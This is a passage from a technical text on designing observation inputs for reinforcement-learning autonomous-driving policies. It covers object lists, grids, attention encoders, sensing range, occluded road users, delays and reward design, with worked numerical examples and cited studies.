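Three numbers were enough to describe the crossing example because it had one other car and both paths were fixed. On a real road the number of vehicles keeps changing, and the policy also needs the lane layout and the route as inputs. According to Kiran and colleagues, a car's perception system should pass on the lane position, the drivable area, the positions of cars and pedestrians, and the state of traffic lights. The designer has to encode all this for a neural network, and a plain network accepts only a fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed meaning.

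Published layouts range from 20 numbers to more than a million.

| Encoding | Example layout | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour slots | six neighbours on a three-lane highway, plus the ego vehicle | 20 |
| Padded list | 15 vehicles with 7 features each | 105 |
| Objects and road points | 15 road users, 60 map points, 10 route points, 11 other values | 301 |
| Speed grid | 3 lanes of 160 tiles | 480 |
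| Bird's-eye image | 64 × 64 pixels in colour | 12,288 |
| Pedestrian grid | 3 layers of 80 × 60 cells | 14,400 |
| Camera images | 4 views of 434 × 252 pixels in colour | 1,312,416 |

### Coordinates and scaling

Most encodings use ego-centred coordinates, with the ego vehicle at the origin, the x-axis pointing forwards and the y-axis pointing left. If the ego vehicle is at $(x_0, y_0)$ with heading $\psi$, another vehicle at $(x, y)$ gets the coordinates

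$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\psi + (y-y_0)\sin\psi, \qquad y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\psi + (y-y_0)\cos\psi.$$

For an ego vehicle at (100, 50) facing north, a car at (100, 70) has relative coordinates (20, 0), meaning 20 m straight ahead. A car 20 m ahead has the same relative coordinates on any street, whichever way it runs, so the policy can reuse what it has learned. With absolute positions, the network has to compute the relative position itself. In an example scene from *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the ego vehicle is 400.35 m along a highway and another car is at 411.31 m, but the 10.96 m difference is what matters for avoiding a collision.

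Ego-centred coordinates remove the vehicle's location, so anything that depends on location, such as a speed limit, needs a separate input. They are also sensitive to errors in the measured heading. An error of 1° shifts an object 100 m ahead by 1.7 m to the side, about half a lane.

Networks usually train better when all inputs have a similar range. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) scales values such as speed and acceleration to between −1 and 1. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) subtracts each feature's mean over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. The finished policy has to use the same constants as in training. Dividing distances by 100 m and capping the result at 1 gives cars at 110 m and 300 m the same value. Angles need different treatment because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far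 apart as numbers. Replacing the angle with its cosine and sine removes that jump.

### Lists of neighbours

The shortest encodings assign a fixed set of numbers to each position around the ego vehicle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) used the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind in the left, centre and right lanes of a three-lane highway. Three numbers describe each of these six cars, including its distance and relative speed along the road. Adding the ego vehicle's speed and lateral position gives 20 numbers in total.

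Each input always has the same meaning, which makes learning easier, but the layout leaves out everything beyond the nearest car in each direction. If the car ahead swerves to avoid a stationary vehicle, that vehicle appears in the observation only once the swerving car leaves the lane. A neighbouring car that changes lanes jumps from one slot to another. A fourth lane, a junction or a pedestrian would require a new layout.

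A more general list has the same features for each of $N$ vehicles, usually starting with the closest. Wu, Cui and colleagues use position and velocity, which gives $4(N+1)$ numbers including the ego vehicle, but no headings or vehicle sizes. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, add the cosine and sine of the heading and allow for up to 14 other vehicles, padding the list with rows of zeros when there are fewer. They also include a seventh feature, a presence flag that is 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for padding, because in relative coordinates a row of zeros would otherwise describe a car with the same position and velocity as the ego vehicle.

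If there are more vehicles than rows, the observation omits the most distant ones, even when they matter most. Nearby parked cars could fill every row and exclude a car approaching fast from the side.

Sorting by distance causes another problem. As Szőke (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, points out, the observation jumps when two vehicles exchange places in the list. Suppose car A is 20.5 m ahead in the left lane and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. Car B is 20 m ahead in the right lane and pulling away at 2 m/s. With distance and relative speed for each car, the list is

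$$(20,\; 2,\; 20.5,\; -5).$$

After 0.1 s, A is 20 m away and B is 20.2 m away, so the list becomes

$$(20,\; -5,\; 20.2,\; 2).$$

Neither car has moved by more than half a metre relative to the ego vehicle, but two of the four inputs have changed by 7. A network unit with weights (0, −1, 0, −0.2), which depends mainly on the nearest car's closing speed, goes from −1 to 4.6. The policy might brake suddenly although the traffic has barely changed.

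### Encoders that ignore the order

Leurent and Mercat require a driving policy to give each action the same probability regardless of the order in which the other vehicles are listed. A plain network would have to learn this from examples, and 14 vehicles can be listed in about 87 billion orders. The property can instead be built into the network.

One way, often called Deep Sets, is to pass each vehicle through the same small network and combine the results with an operation that ignores order, such as a sum or a maximum. With max pooling, the combined value for each output is the largest that any vehicle produced:

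$$z = \max_i \phi(x_i).$$

Suppose $\phi$ outputs two numbers for each car in the example, its closing speed and a nearness score of $1 - d/100$, where $d$ is its distance in metres. Before the swap, A gives (5, 0.795) and B gives (−2, 0.80), so the pooled maximum is (5, 0.80). After the swap, A gives (5, 0.80) and B gives (−2, 0.798), so the maximum is still (5, 0.80). Listing the cars in the opposite order doesn't change it either. The program has to leave padding out of the maximum, because a row of zeros would get a nearness score of 1.

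Max pooling can lose the information about which features belong to the same car. The result (5, 0.80) could also come from a single car 20 m away that is closing at 5 m/s, or from a harmless car 20 m away and another 80 m away that is closing at 5 m/s. A third output, closing speed divided by distance, distinguishes these two scenes because it is 0.25 in the first and 0.06 in the second. A trained encoder can learn such combinations, but only if it has enough outputs.

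Attention combines the vehicles with a weighted average instead. In Leurent and Mercat's version, the network computes a query vector $q$ from the ego vehicle's features, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from those of each vehicle, including the ego vehicle. The output is

$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If only A and B took part and their exponents were 2 and 0, A would get a weight of 0.88 and B 0.12. Reordering the list moves each weight along with its value, so the sum stays the same. In their trained network, one set of weights concentrated on cars from the left and another on cars from the front and right. When an approaching car turned enough to show that it would not cross the ego vehicle's path, its weight dropped and the ego vehicle started moving.

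Order-independent encoders also make it practical to include the road. Guillen-Perez describes each of the 15 closest road users by position, velocity, heading, length, width and type, and adds the 50 closest points on lane centrelines and 10 on pedestrian crossings. The number of points limits how much road the policy observes. With three lanes and a point every metre, 50 points would cover about 8 m in each direction. Rowe and colleagues instead use road segments, each with a position, length, orientation and type, so a single entry can cover a longer stretch.

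### Grids

A grid has a fixed size however many vehicles it contains, and the vehicles don't have to be listed in any order. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, divided three highway lanes into tiles 1 m long, from 60 m behind the ego vehicle to 100 m ahead. An occupied tile holds the vehicle's speed, an empty tile holds 0, and a tile off the road holds −1.

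With this scheme, a stationary car has the value 0, the same as empty road. Makantasis and colleagues assumed that highway vehicles would not suddenly stop, but the encoding would be dangerous at the end of a traffic jam. A separate layer for occupancy solves the problem. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) uses one layer for occupancy, one for relative speed and one for relative heading. Its junctions started with 5 to 30 pedestrians and gained five more every ten seconds, but the input stayed the same size.

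The cells in that grid measure 0.25 m, small enough to locate a pedestrian well. With 2 m cells and no exact coordinates, gaps of 0.1 m and 1.9 m to a stationary car can produce the same observation, so the policy cannot learn to stop 1 m behind it. Smaller cells require much more memory and computation, because halving their side length quadruples their number. A square of 100 m by 100 m has 2,500 cells per layer at 2 m and 160,000 at 0.25 m.

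### Bird's-eye and camera images

A bird's-eye image is a drawing of the scene from above, which can show curved lanes and junctions that don't fit a highway grid. Delavari and colleagues describe a 64 × 64 pixel image with the ego vehicle in blue at the bottom centre, lanes in red and other vehicles in green. This image leaves out traffic behind the ego vehicle, which is a serious gap for lane changes. If the image covers 64 m, each pixel is 1 m wide, so a drift of 0.4 m from the lane centre may not show up. Where a car and a lane marking overlap, one colour also hides the other, so some designers give lanes, drivable area and pedestrians separate layers.

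The program needs a map and a list of detected objects to draw such an image, and any perception errors end up in the drawing. Camera images avoid that step and can show brake lights, debris or a pedestrian's posture, but the network has to infer distances from the pixels. Delavari and colleagues report that many researchers found training more stable when they added numbers such as speed or steering angle to the image.

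Low resolution limits how far away a camera-based policy can detect objects. If a camera has a 90° field of view and its image is $W$ pixels wide, an object of width $w$ at distance $D$ straight ahead covers about $Ww/(2D)$ pixels. A car 1.8 m wide at 50 m therefore covers 1.5 pixels in an image 84 pixels wide, the width one reviewed study used, and 7.8 pixels in an image 434 pixels wide.

### Comparisons between encodings

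Leurent and Mercat compared a plain network with a padded list as input, a convolutional network with a grid, and an attention network with a list. The ego vehicle had to turn left at a busy four-way junction, and could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It received a reward of 1 for driving at full speed and −5 for a collision. All three networks were deep Q-networks with 30,000 to 34,000 weights and the same training settings. Each trained for 4,000 episodes with 120 random seeds.

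The plain network learned to accelerate and crashed often, because it made little use of the information about other cars. The grid network learned to brake but waited until the junction was completely clear. The attention network also slowed down, but it used gaps in the traffic and earned the highest return. Since the plain and attention networks received the same features for each vehicle, the difference between them comes from how they process the list. The grid result is harder to interpret because its 32 × 32 cells measured 2 m each, so if the ego vehicle was in the middle, the grid extended only 32 m in each direction. A car at 10 m/s covers that in 3.2 s, which may explain some of the network's caution.

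*Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) also found that attention made a deep Q-network safer at both an intersection and a roundabout. At the roundabout, the version with attention froze in only 3.28% of 10,000 test episodes.

Guillen-Perez tested three encoders on 1,000 unseen scenes of recorded traffic. The policies using these encoders learned by imitating human drivers, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

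| Encoder | Success | Collision | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one flat list | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Separate encoders with max pooling | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Attention between all objects | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |

The flat list had only 279 numbers and apparently left out the route, so the improvement from switching to the attention network may partly come from the extra information. Changing the training method had a larger effect than changing the encoder. With the same attention network, reinforcement learning from the recorded data raised success to 54.4% and cut collisions to 4.1%.

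Attention did best in all these tests, but none of them compared it with max pooling under reinforcement learning. Szőke trained one highway policy on a list and another on images, but also gave them different actions, so any difference between them cannot be attributed to the encoding alone.

### How far the vehicle has to see

The policy can only react to an object once it appears in the observation. If the ego vehicle approaches an object with closing speed $\Delta v$, decides every $\tau$ seconds, brakes at rate $b$ and should keep a margin $d_0$, it needs a range of at least

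$$d = \Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b} + d_0.$$

The first term covers the worst case, in which the object comes into range just after a decision. The formula applies to an object that is stationary or keeps a constant speed in the same direction. The table uses a decision interval of 1 s and a margin of 5 m.

| Closing speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
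| 50 km/h | 67 m | 43 m | 31 m |
| 100 km/h | 226 m | 129 m | 81 m |
| 130 km/h | 367 m | 204 m | 123 m |

The car that Makantasis and colleagues trained could sense 100 m ahead, chose an action once a second and braked at 2 m/s² at most. It could therefore avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone at speeds up to 63 km/h, although it could also change lanes. Mokhtari and Wagner's grid reaches 16 m ahead of the vehicle's centre, about 14 m ahead of its bumper. At their speed limit of 10 m/s, with 15 decisions per second, the car would have to brake at 3.8 m/s² or more to stop within that distance, even with no safety margin.

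Rowe and colleagues include road users within 100 m in the observation. A vehicle that makes a decision every 0.3 s, brakes at 4 m/s² and keeps a margin of 5 m can stop for a stationary obstacle within that distance at speeds up to 95 km/h.

At a junction, the observation range needed depends on how long the ego vehicle takes to cross. If crossing takes 5 s, the vehicle must see cross traffic travelling at 50 km/h from 69 m away, and traffic travelling at 80 km/h from 111 m away. Braking doesn't remove the danger from an oncoming car in the same lane, so the vehicle must see that car from far enough away to steer out of its path.

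A longer range is of little use if the discount factor is so low that a collision several seconds ahead carries almost no weight.

### The ego vehicle and its route

Relative positions and speeds don't tell the policy how fast it is going or where it should go. Most road-driving policies need the following inputs, either directly or in a form from which the network can work them out:

- **Speed.** Without it, a stationary car ahead of a moving ego vehicle looks the same as an oncoming car ahead of a stationary one. If actions change the acceleration or steering gradually, the policy needs their current values too.
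- **Lane offset and heading error.** The offset is the distance from the lane centre, and the heading error is the angle between the vehicle and the lane. A car 0.4 m left of the centre at 15 m/s will be 0.9 m off after a second if it points 2° to the left, but nearly back in the centre if it points 2° to the right.
- **The route.** Guillen-Perez gives the policy ten points along the path ahead, and the distance and direction of the destination.
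- **Signals.** The usual encoding is one input for each colour, set to 1 for the colour that is showing and 0 for the others. Rowe and colleagues add an "unknown" value and the position of the signal.

Guillen-Perez takes the route points from the path the human driver later followed. If a designer samples such points at equal time intervals, their spacing shows when the human slowed down, which a car on a new trip could not know. Sampling at equal distances avoids this.

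Rowe and colleagues give only a command of left, straight, right or unknown. The program checks the point 20 m ahead along the recorded path and reports a turn if it is more than 2 m to one side. This command reveals much less about the human's driving, but it can come too late. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs 28 m to slow from 50 km/h to 18 km/h for a turn. The rule can also report a turn when the car is only following a bend, because on a curve with a radius of less than about 100 m, the point 20 m ahead is more than 2 m to the side.

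The policy controls vehicles of different sizes, so its inputs include the ego vehicle's length and width. Each vehicle also gets random reward weights for collisions, comfort and other terms at the start of an episode. The policy receives these weights as inputs because its other inputs don't indicate whether it should drive cautiously or aggressively.

### Self-play from camera images

Most self-play systems use lists of objects and road segments because these take little computation to produce. Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, a simulator that can also produce camera images fast enough for self-play. It draws road users as boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It simulates 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor, although training a large image network is slower.

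Reinforcement learning directly from images would have taken too many steps for the large driving networks, so a small teacher policy was trained first, using PPO for 25 billion steps. The teacher received objects and road segments as input and combined them by max pooling. A student policy then learned to drive from four camera views. While the student controlled the vehicles, the teacher drove the next 4 s from the same situation in a copy of the simulation, and the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's path. Because the student's own driving determined which situations came up, it also learned to recover from its mistakes. It trained for 150 million steps, with images 210 pixels wide at first and 434 pixels wide for the last 25 million.

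Rowe and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning from images, using a smaller network for both. Learning from the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a driving score of 60, not counting the steps spent training the teacher. The score is the percentage of drives completed minus the percentages in which the vehicle collided or left the road.

To move the student to real cameras, they paired real photographs with Gigapixel's drawings of the same scenes. They retrained only the network's image-processing part, not the planning part, to produce similar internal features for both. On HUGSIM, a driving test in realistic reconstructions of real scenes, the student scored 38.5, while the same kind of network trained to imitate humans scored 35.7. In a simpler version of the student that planned only one path, leaving out the feature matching cut the score from 33.2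 to 18.5.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, the student did worse than the imitator, scoring 21.6 to the imitator's 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the student often gave way to aggressive drivers and got stuck, while the imitator drove fast enough to escape them. Across the whole test, the student's average collision speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator.

The boxes in Gigapixel cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or difficult lighting. The student also receives less information than its teacher. Rowe and colleagues gave both the same coarse route command to reduce this difference, but the teacher's list can still include a vehicle hidden from the cameras. If the teacher brakes for a car behind a van, the student has to copy the braking even though the car doesn't appear in its camera images.

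## Supplying what a single observation leaves out

The student policy cannot learn when to brake because its camera images are the same with or without a car behind the van. Designers can check for such gaps with a look-alike test, in which they look for two situations that produce the same observation but require different actions. If such a pair exists, the observation is not a Markov state, and more training won't help a policy that relies on it alone. The queue example fails this test if the observation leaves out the remaining time.

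### A car 20 m away

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction and observes only the positions of other vehicles. One car is 20 m from the point where the paths cross. If that car is parked, the ego vehicle should go. If it is moving at 15 m/s, it will arrive in 1.3 s, while the ego vehicle, accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², needs 3 s to travel the 9 m across the road. The observation is the same in both cases, so a policy that always responds to it with the same action will either hit the moving car or never get past the parked one.

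Choosing at random is a poor compromise. Let the policy decide every 0.5 s and go with probability $q$ whenever it observes a car at 20 m. A moving car is at that distance for one decision only, so the ego vehicle hits it with probability $q$. At a parked car, the ego vehicle waits for $(1-q)/q$ decisions on average. If half the cars are parked and the rewards are again −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arrival, the average return is about

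$$\tfrac12\left[1 - 0.01\,\frac{1-q}{q}\right] + \tfrac12\left[(1-q) - 10q\right].$$

This is highest at $q = \sqrt{0.01/11}$, or about 3%. The best policy without speeds therefore waits 16 s at a parked car and still hits 3% of moving cars. If the observation included the other car's speed, the policy could avoid both the wait and the collisions.

Failing to distinguish two situations does less harm when they have different futures but the same best action. The policy can still act correctly, although its value estimates average over the two.

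### Velocity

The simplest remedy is to include each vehicle's measured velocity. If the sensors only provide positions or images, the designer can stack frames, giving the policy the last few observations together. Two positions measured $\Delta t$ apart give a speed, but if each has a typical error of $\sigma$, the speed has a typical error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\Delta t$. With position errors of 0.1 m, that is 1.4 m/s for frames 0.1 s apart and 0.28 m/s for frames 0.5 s apart. The frames also need a common coordinate system. Otherwise, if the ego vehicle turns by 5° between two frames, a parked car 50 m ahead appears to jump 4.4 m sideways.

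In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained three self-play policies that differ in what they observe. The first receives a list of nearby objects, including hidden ones, with exact speeds. The second receives the same list without other vehicles' speeds or the ego vehicle's lane offset and heading error. The third receives simple drawings of the view from four cameras. All three trained with PPO for 50 billion steps on CARLA maps. The table gives results in medium traffic on those maps, where a vehicle gets a new destination whenever it reaches one, and in full traffic on road layouts from the Waymo dataset, where each vehicle has only one destination.

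| Observation | Collisions, CARLA maps | Goals reached, CARLA maps | Collisions, Waymo layouts | Arrivals, Waymo layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 4.3% | 15.4 | 1.5% | 72% |
| List without speeds and lane position | 3.7% | 12.8 | 2.9% | 59% |
| Camera views | 6.0% | 11.2 | 0.6% | 86% |

On the familiar maps, the policy without speeds reached fewer goals but had no more collisions, so it may have compensated by driving more cautiously. On the unfamiliar layouts, its collision rate was twice that of the policy with the full list. Its off-road rate also doubled, so the missing lane inputs may have contributed to the collisions along with the missing speeds.

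### Other drivers' intentions

An oncoming car 30 m away may be about to turn off or continue straight, and its position and speed can be identical in both cases. Its recent motion gives a clue: a car braking at 3 m/s² for a turn loses 0.3 m/s in 0.1 s, which measurement errors can easily hide, but 1.5 m/s in half a second. A designer can add the acceleration and turn signal to the observation, stack frames covering at least half a second, or use a recurrent network, which learns what information to pass from one step to the next and so doesn't need a fixed time window.

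None of these remedies reveals an intention that another driver has not yet acted on, so the policy has to choose an action that works well enough on average over what that driver might do.

### Road users hidden from view

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) studies two versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses next to a van. In the first, the pedestrian is visible at the start, disappears behind the van and then steps out. In the second, the pedestrian stays hidden until stepping out. While the pedestrian is hidden, an agent with memory can distinguish the first version from an empty crossing, but not the second.

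For the first version, the program can keep the hidden pedestrian in the list, with the last known position and the time since the last sighting. Someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s and has been hidden for 2 s is still within 3 m of that position. Stacked frames are less reliable because the pedestrian vanishes from the input once the last frame showing them drops out. In an example from *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026), a planner called SparseDrive dropped a road user who had disappeared behind another vehicle, and planned a path that crossed the one this road user went on to take. BeyondSight kept an estimate of the hidden road user and left more room.

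For road users that have never been visible, one approach is to assume the worst. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, find the point on each crossing lane where the view ends and assume that a car is there, driving at the speed limit. Their observation describes a scene with 24 numbers:

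- the ego vehicle's speed and its distances to the stop line and the goal;
- for each of the five most critical vehicles, its speed, its distance to the zone where the two paths overlap, and the ego vehicle's distance to that zone;
- the same three numbers for an assumed hidden car on each of up to two crossing lanes.

The policy receives the latest five scenes, or 120 numbers. Each distance $x$ enters as $\sqrt{x/d_{\max}}$, so the nearest quarter of the range takes up half of the scale.

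Kamran and colleagues trained two deep Q-networks with these inputs in CARLA, placing an obstacle at random in each episode. The policy could stop, drive at 1 m/s or drive at 5 m/s. The first network received a penalty only for collisions, while the second also received one for risky situations. Both reached high success rates, but the first often drove fast towards a blind junction and stopped suddenly, while the second slowed down earlier. The second also succeeded more often in most of the harder tests, which included denser traffic, an obstacle closer to the junction, noisy speed measurements and a sensor range of 40 m instead of 70 m. Since both networks had the same inputs, information about hidden areas was not enough to produce cautious driving.

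A hand-written rule that required safety against every assumed car failed at the 40 m range because no moment ever qualified as safe to go. For example, with a speed limit of 50 km/h, an assumed car 40 m away arrives in 2.9 s, but a vehicle accelerating from rest at 1.5 m/s², the maximum that Kamran and colleagues assumed, takes 3.5 s to cover 9 m. Waiting doesn't help, because under the rule there is always another assumed car just beyond the edge of the view.

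When an obstacle blocks the view, moving forward can help. Suppose the corner of a wall is 3 m to the left of the ego vehicle's path and 4 m short of the centre of the crossing lane. From a sensor $a$ metres short of the lane centre, the visible stretch of that lane to the left is

$$x = \frac{3a}{a-4}.$$

The view extends 5 m when the car is 10 m away, 15 m when it is 5 m away and 27 m when it is 4.5 m away. The last half metre nearly doubles the view, so a policy can benefit greatly from an action that lets the car creep forward.

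Isele and colleagues tested this on a left turn across two lanes. Their grid marks the cells the ego vehicle cannot see and leaves out any cars in them. The table shows the ego vehicle's collision rate for three lengths of roadside obstacle.

| Method | 30 m obstacle | 60 m obstacle | 90 m obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: wait or go | 29.2% | 36.7% | 27.9% |
| Learned: speed control throughout | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.8% |
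| Learned: wait, creep or go | 7.1% | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| Time-to-collision rule with creeping | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The wait-or-go list had worked best on the open six-lane road but worked worst here, because the car could not move to get a better view before crossing. The rule avoided every collision, but it took about 29 s per crossing, compared with 12–16 s for the learned creeping policy, and ran out of time in 12–17% of trials. Other cars never braked in this experiment, so the collision rates are probably higher than they would be among drivers who react.

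### From worst cases to probabilities

Instead of assuming that a hidden road user exists, a program can estimate how likely it is. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything observed so far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is behind a van. The ego vehicle creeps forward until it can see half of the hidden area, which turns out to be empty. If the pedestrian was equally likely to be in either half, the probability falls to

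$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9} = 5.3\%.$$

If the model behind it is correct, the belief state is Markov and can replace the full history. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats a pedestrian's existence, motion and intention as uncertain in this way. But exact planning over beliefs becomes intractable as the problem grows, according to *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). That paper represents possible hidden vehicles by random samples and uses a simplified calculation of where they could go. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) moves much of the computation into training. It generates plausible but dangerous scenes with hidden road users and uses them to learn a map of risk over space and time for the planner.

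Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, use probabilities to restrict the actions of an existing controller, which may be a learned policy. They simulate many drives from the current position and speed, with emergency braking whenever a pedestrian comes into view, and count the share $\Psi$ that stay free of collisions. If the designer tolerates a risk of $\epsilon$, the allowed accelerations are those that satisfy

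$$\text{rate of change of } \Psi \;\ge\; -\eta\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\Psi = 0.995$, the probability of safety may fall by at most 0.0025 per second. If it is below 0.99, it has to rise. The method comes with a proof that the overall risk stays within the limit, but the proof depends on a correct model of how often pedestrians appear and how they move.

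Wang and colleagues argue that learned policies struggle with hidden dangers because a network cannot connect an object to a safe action when the object is missing from its input. This is a serious problem for imitation learning, but reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes of the policy's actions. If cars sometimes emerge from behind a building during training, the resulting collisions lower the average return for driving fast past that kind of corner, even though the cars were hidden when the policy chose its speed.

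The camera policy that Yin and colleagues trained did learn this. They let the camera policy and the full-list policy take over the same vehicle hundreds of times as it approached a blind corner that hid an oncoming car. The camera policy approached more slowly and was further from the car when it came into view. At similar corners with nothing behind them, the camera policy was just as cautious, whereas the full-list policy accelerated. In another test, removing a completely hidden road user did not change the camera policy's braking but did change the full-list policy's.

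Designers who use object lists can apply the same restriction by tracing lines of sight and deleting from the list any object the vehicle could not detect. The hidden vehicles must stay in the simulation, or the policy would learn that blind corners are safe.

### Delayed observations and commands

A car also reacts to its surroundings with a delay. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) distinguishes observation delay, such as the time a perception system takes to process a scene, from execution delay, the time between a command and its effect.

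Suppose commands take effect after 0.3 s and the policy decides every 0.1 s. Two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, each 14 m from an obstacle. The first has already sent three commands to brake at 4 m/s², and the second has sent three commands to hold its speed. None of these commands has taken effect yet, so a policy without memory receives the same observation in both cars. If both now brake at 4 m/s², the first stops after 12.5 m, but the second needs 15.5 m and hits the obstacle, so it should have steered away instead.

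Adding the pending commands to the observation remedies this. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a task with a delay of $n$ steps becomes an ordinary MDP when the state includes the last $n$ actions. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the same extension works for observation delay, because the last known state and the actions since then contain everything needed to predict the current state. With the 91 combinations of steering and acceleration that Sisask and colleagues use, three pending actions can form 753,571 sequences. That is too many for a table, but a neural network needs only six more inputs, the steering and acceleration values of each pending action.

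If the delay varies, its length is also missing from the observation. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (2024) therefore gives the policy the delayed observation, the recent actions and the length of the delay, and marks which actions came after the observation.

### Traffic lights, vehicle response and grip

The colour of a traffic light doesn't show how long it will last. In the training environment of Sisask and colleagues, lights change at random times and each colour lasts between 0.5 and 10 s, but the policy observes only the current colour. A car 30 m from the line at 50 km/h needs 2.2 s to reach it. If the light has already been green for 9 s, it will change before the car arrives, but it may not if it has just turned green. Adding the time since the last change to the observation helps if the vehicle was close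 enough to see that change. A countdown should be an input only if the real vehicle would also receive one.

The vehicle's own response can vary too. Sisask and colleagues hid their random steering and acceleration factors, called gains, from the policy. A policy trained without these random gains steered too much or too little in CARLA. At 10 m/s, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering angle of 5° turns at about 18.6° per second. With a steering gain of 1.1, it turns at 20.4° per second and is 0.16 m off the intended path after one second. A policy trained with hidden gains has to correct such errors as they appear, because it can't rely on a precise response to each command as it could with a single fixed gain.

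*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, which instead gives each policy its vehicle's dynamics as inputs. The policy can then adapt at once, for example to a large turning circle, but someone has to measure the same quantities on the real vehicle. Properties such as length are easy to supply, but the exact response of worn brakes is better left out of the inputs and varied in training.

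Tyre grip is harder to infer from driving. Sisask and colleagues use friction coefficients of 0.7 to 1.3, which allow top speeds of 42 to 57 km/h in a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car taking that bend at 35 km/h behaves the same with either coefficient, so the limit can't be inferred from its past motion. A rain or temperature sensor may help, but otherwise the policy has to choose a speed that is safe when grip is poor.

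### Rewards based on facts the policy cannot observe

A designer can also make the opposite mistake of adding a reward that depends on something outside the observation. This is easy to do in simulation, where the reward function can read privileged data, which the vehicle would not have.

Suppose a reward function subtracts the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and the speed limit, but the policy doesn't receive the limit. If half of the otherwise identical streets have a limit of 30 km/h and half have a limit of 50 km/h, the best policy drives at 40 km/h everywhere, which is too fast on half of the streets and too slow on the rest. More training will not remove this error, and the varying penalties for the same behaviour make learning noisier.

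A target speed that depends on hidden road users is more dangerous. Suppose the target is 10 km/h when a pedestrian is behind a parked van and 50 km/h otherwise, and a pedestrian is there 2% of the time. The average squared penalty is smallest at 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 50 = 49.2 km/h. The designer added the lower target to make the vehicle careful, but the policy learns to slow down by less than 1 km/h.

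The collision penalty also depends on hidden facts, since it applies even if the pedestrian was invisible until the last moment. The reward is still sound because the collision really happened, and averaging over hidden pedestrians balances the risk against the disadvantage of slowing down. *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly computes rewards from a vehicle's current situation while the policy receives delayed information. Privileged data is safe to use for measuring what happened, but it causes problems when it sets a target that the policy cannot know.

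If a target or preference varies, the policy needs it as an input. Yin and colleagues reward some vehicles for driving up to half a metre to one side of the lane centre, and give each policy its vehicle's target offset. Their reward also uses the vehicle's exact lane offset and heading. The camera policy doesn't receive these, but it can estimate them from the lane markings in its images. Knox and colleagues suggest that one reward function could likewise cover several regions with different driving cultures if the observation identifies the region.

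### When memory is worth its cost

Stacking frames multiplies the size of the input. With five frames, the input from the four small camera images that Yin and colleagues use would grow from 62,208 numbers to 311,040. A recurrent network avoids this growth, but it has to train on steps in their original order, and the program must clear the network's memory at the start of each episode. Both methods also give the network more irrelevant patterns to learn.

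Policies without memory can drive very well in simulation. Gigaflow's policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that copies of it driving together averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. In that test, the reward weights favoured safety, and the vehicles' response had less random variation than in training. The policy also set records on benchmarks built from real sensor data, which include hidden objects and missing traffic-light states. However, it receives other vehicles' speeds directly, so it doesn't need memory to calculate them.

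Sisask and colleagues trained one network with memory and one without, and the network without memory had fewer collisions with vehicles in CARLA. The networks also differed in architecture and in how much driving they learned from, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory helps.

A designer should first supply any missing quantity that the vehicle can measure directly, such as speed or its own pending commands. Memory is more useful when a pedestrian has gone out of sight, a driver has started to slow down, or measurements are noisy. If the speed stays constant and readings have independent errors of 1 m/s, averaging five of them reduces the error to 0.45 m/s. Sisask and colleagues assume perfect observation in their simulator and expect to have to add hidden objects and detection errors to training before their policies can work on real roads. Comparing policies with and without memory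 under those conditions would be more informative than the results so far.

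## Dividing steering and acceleration into a finite set

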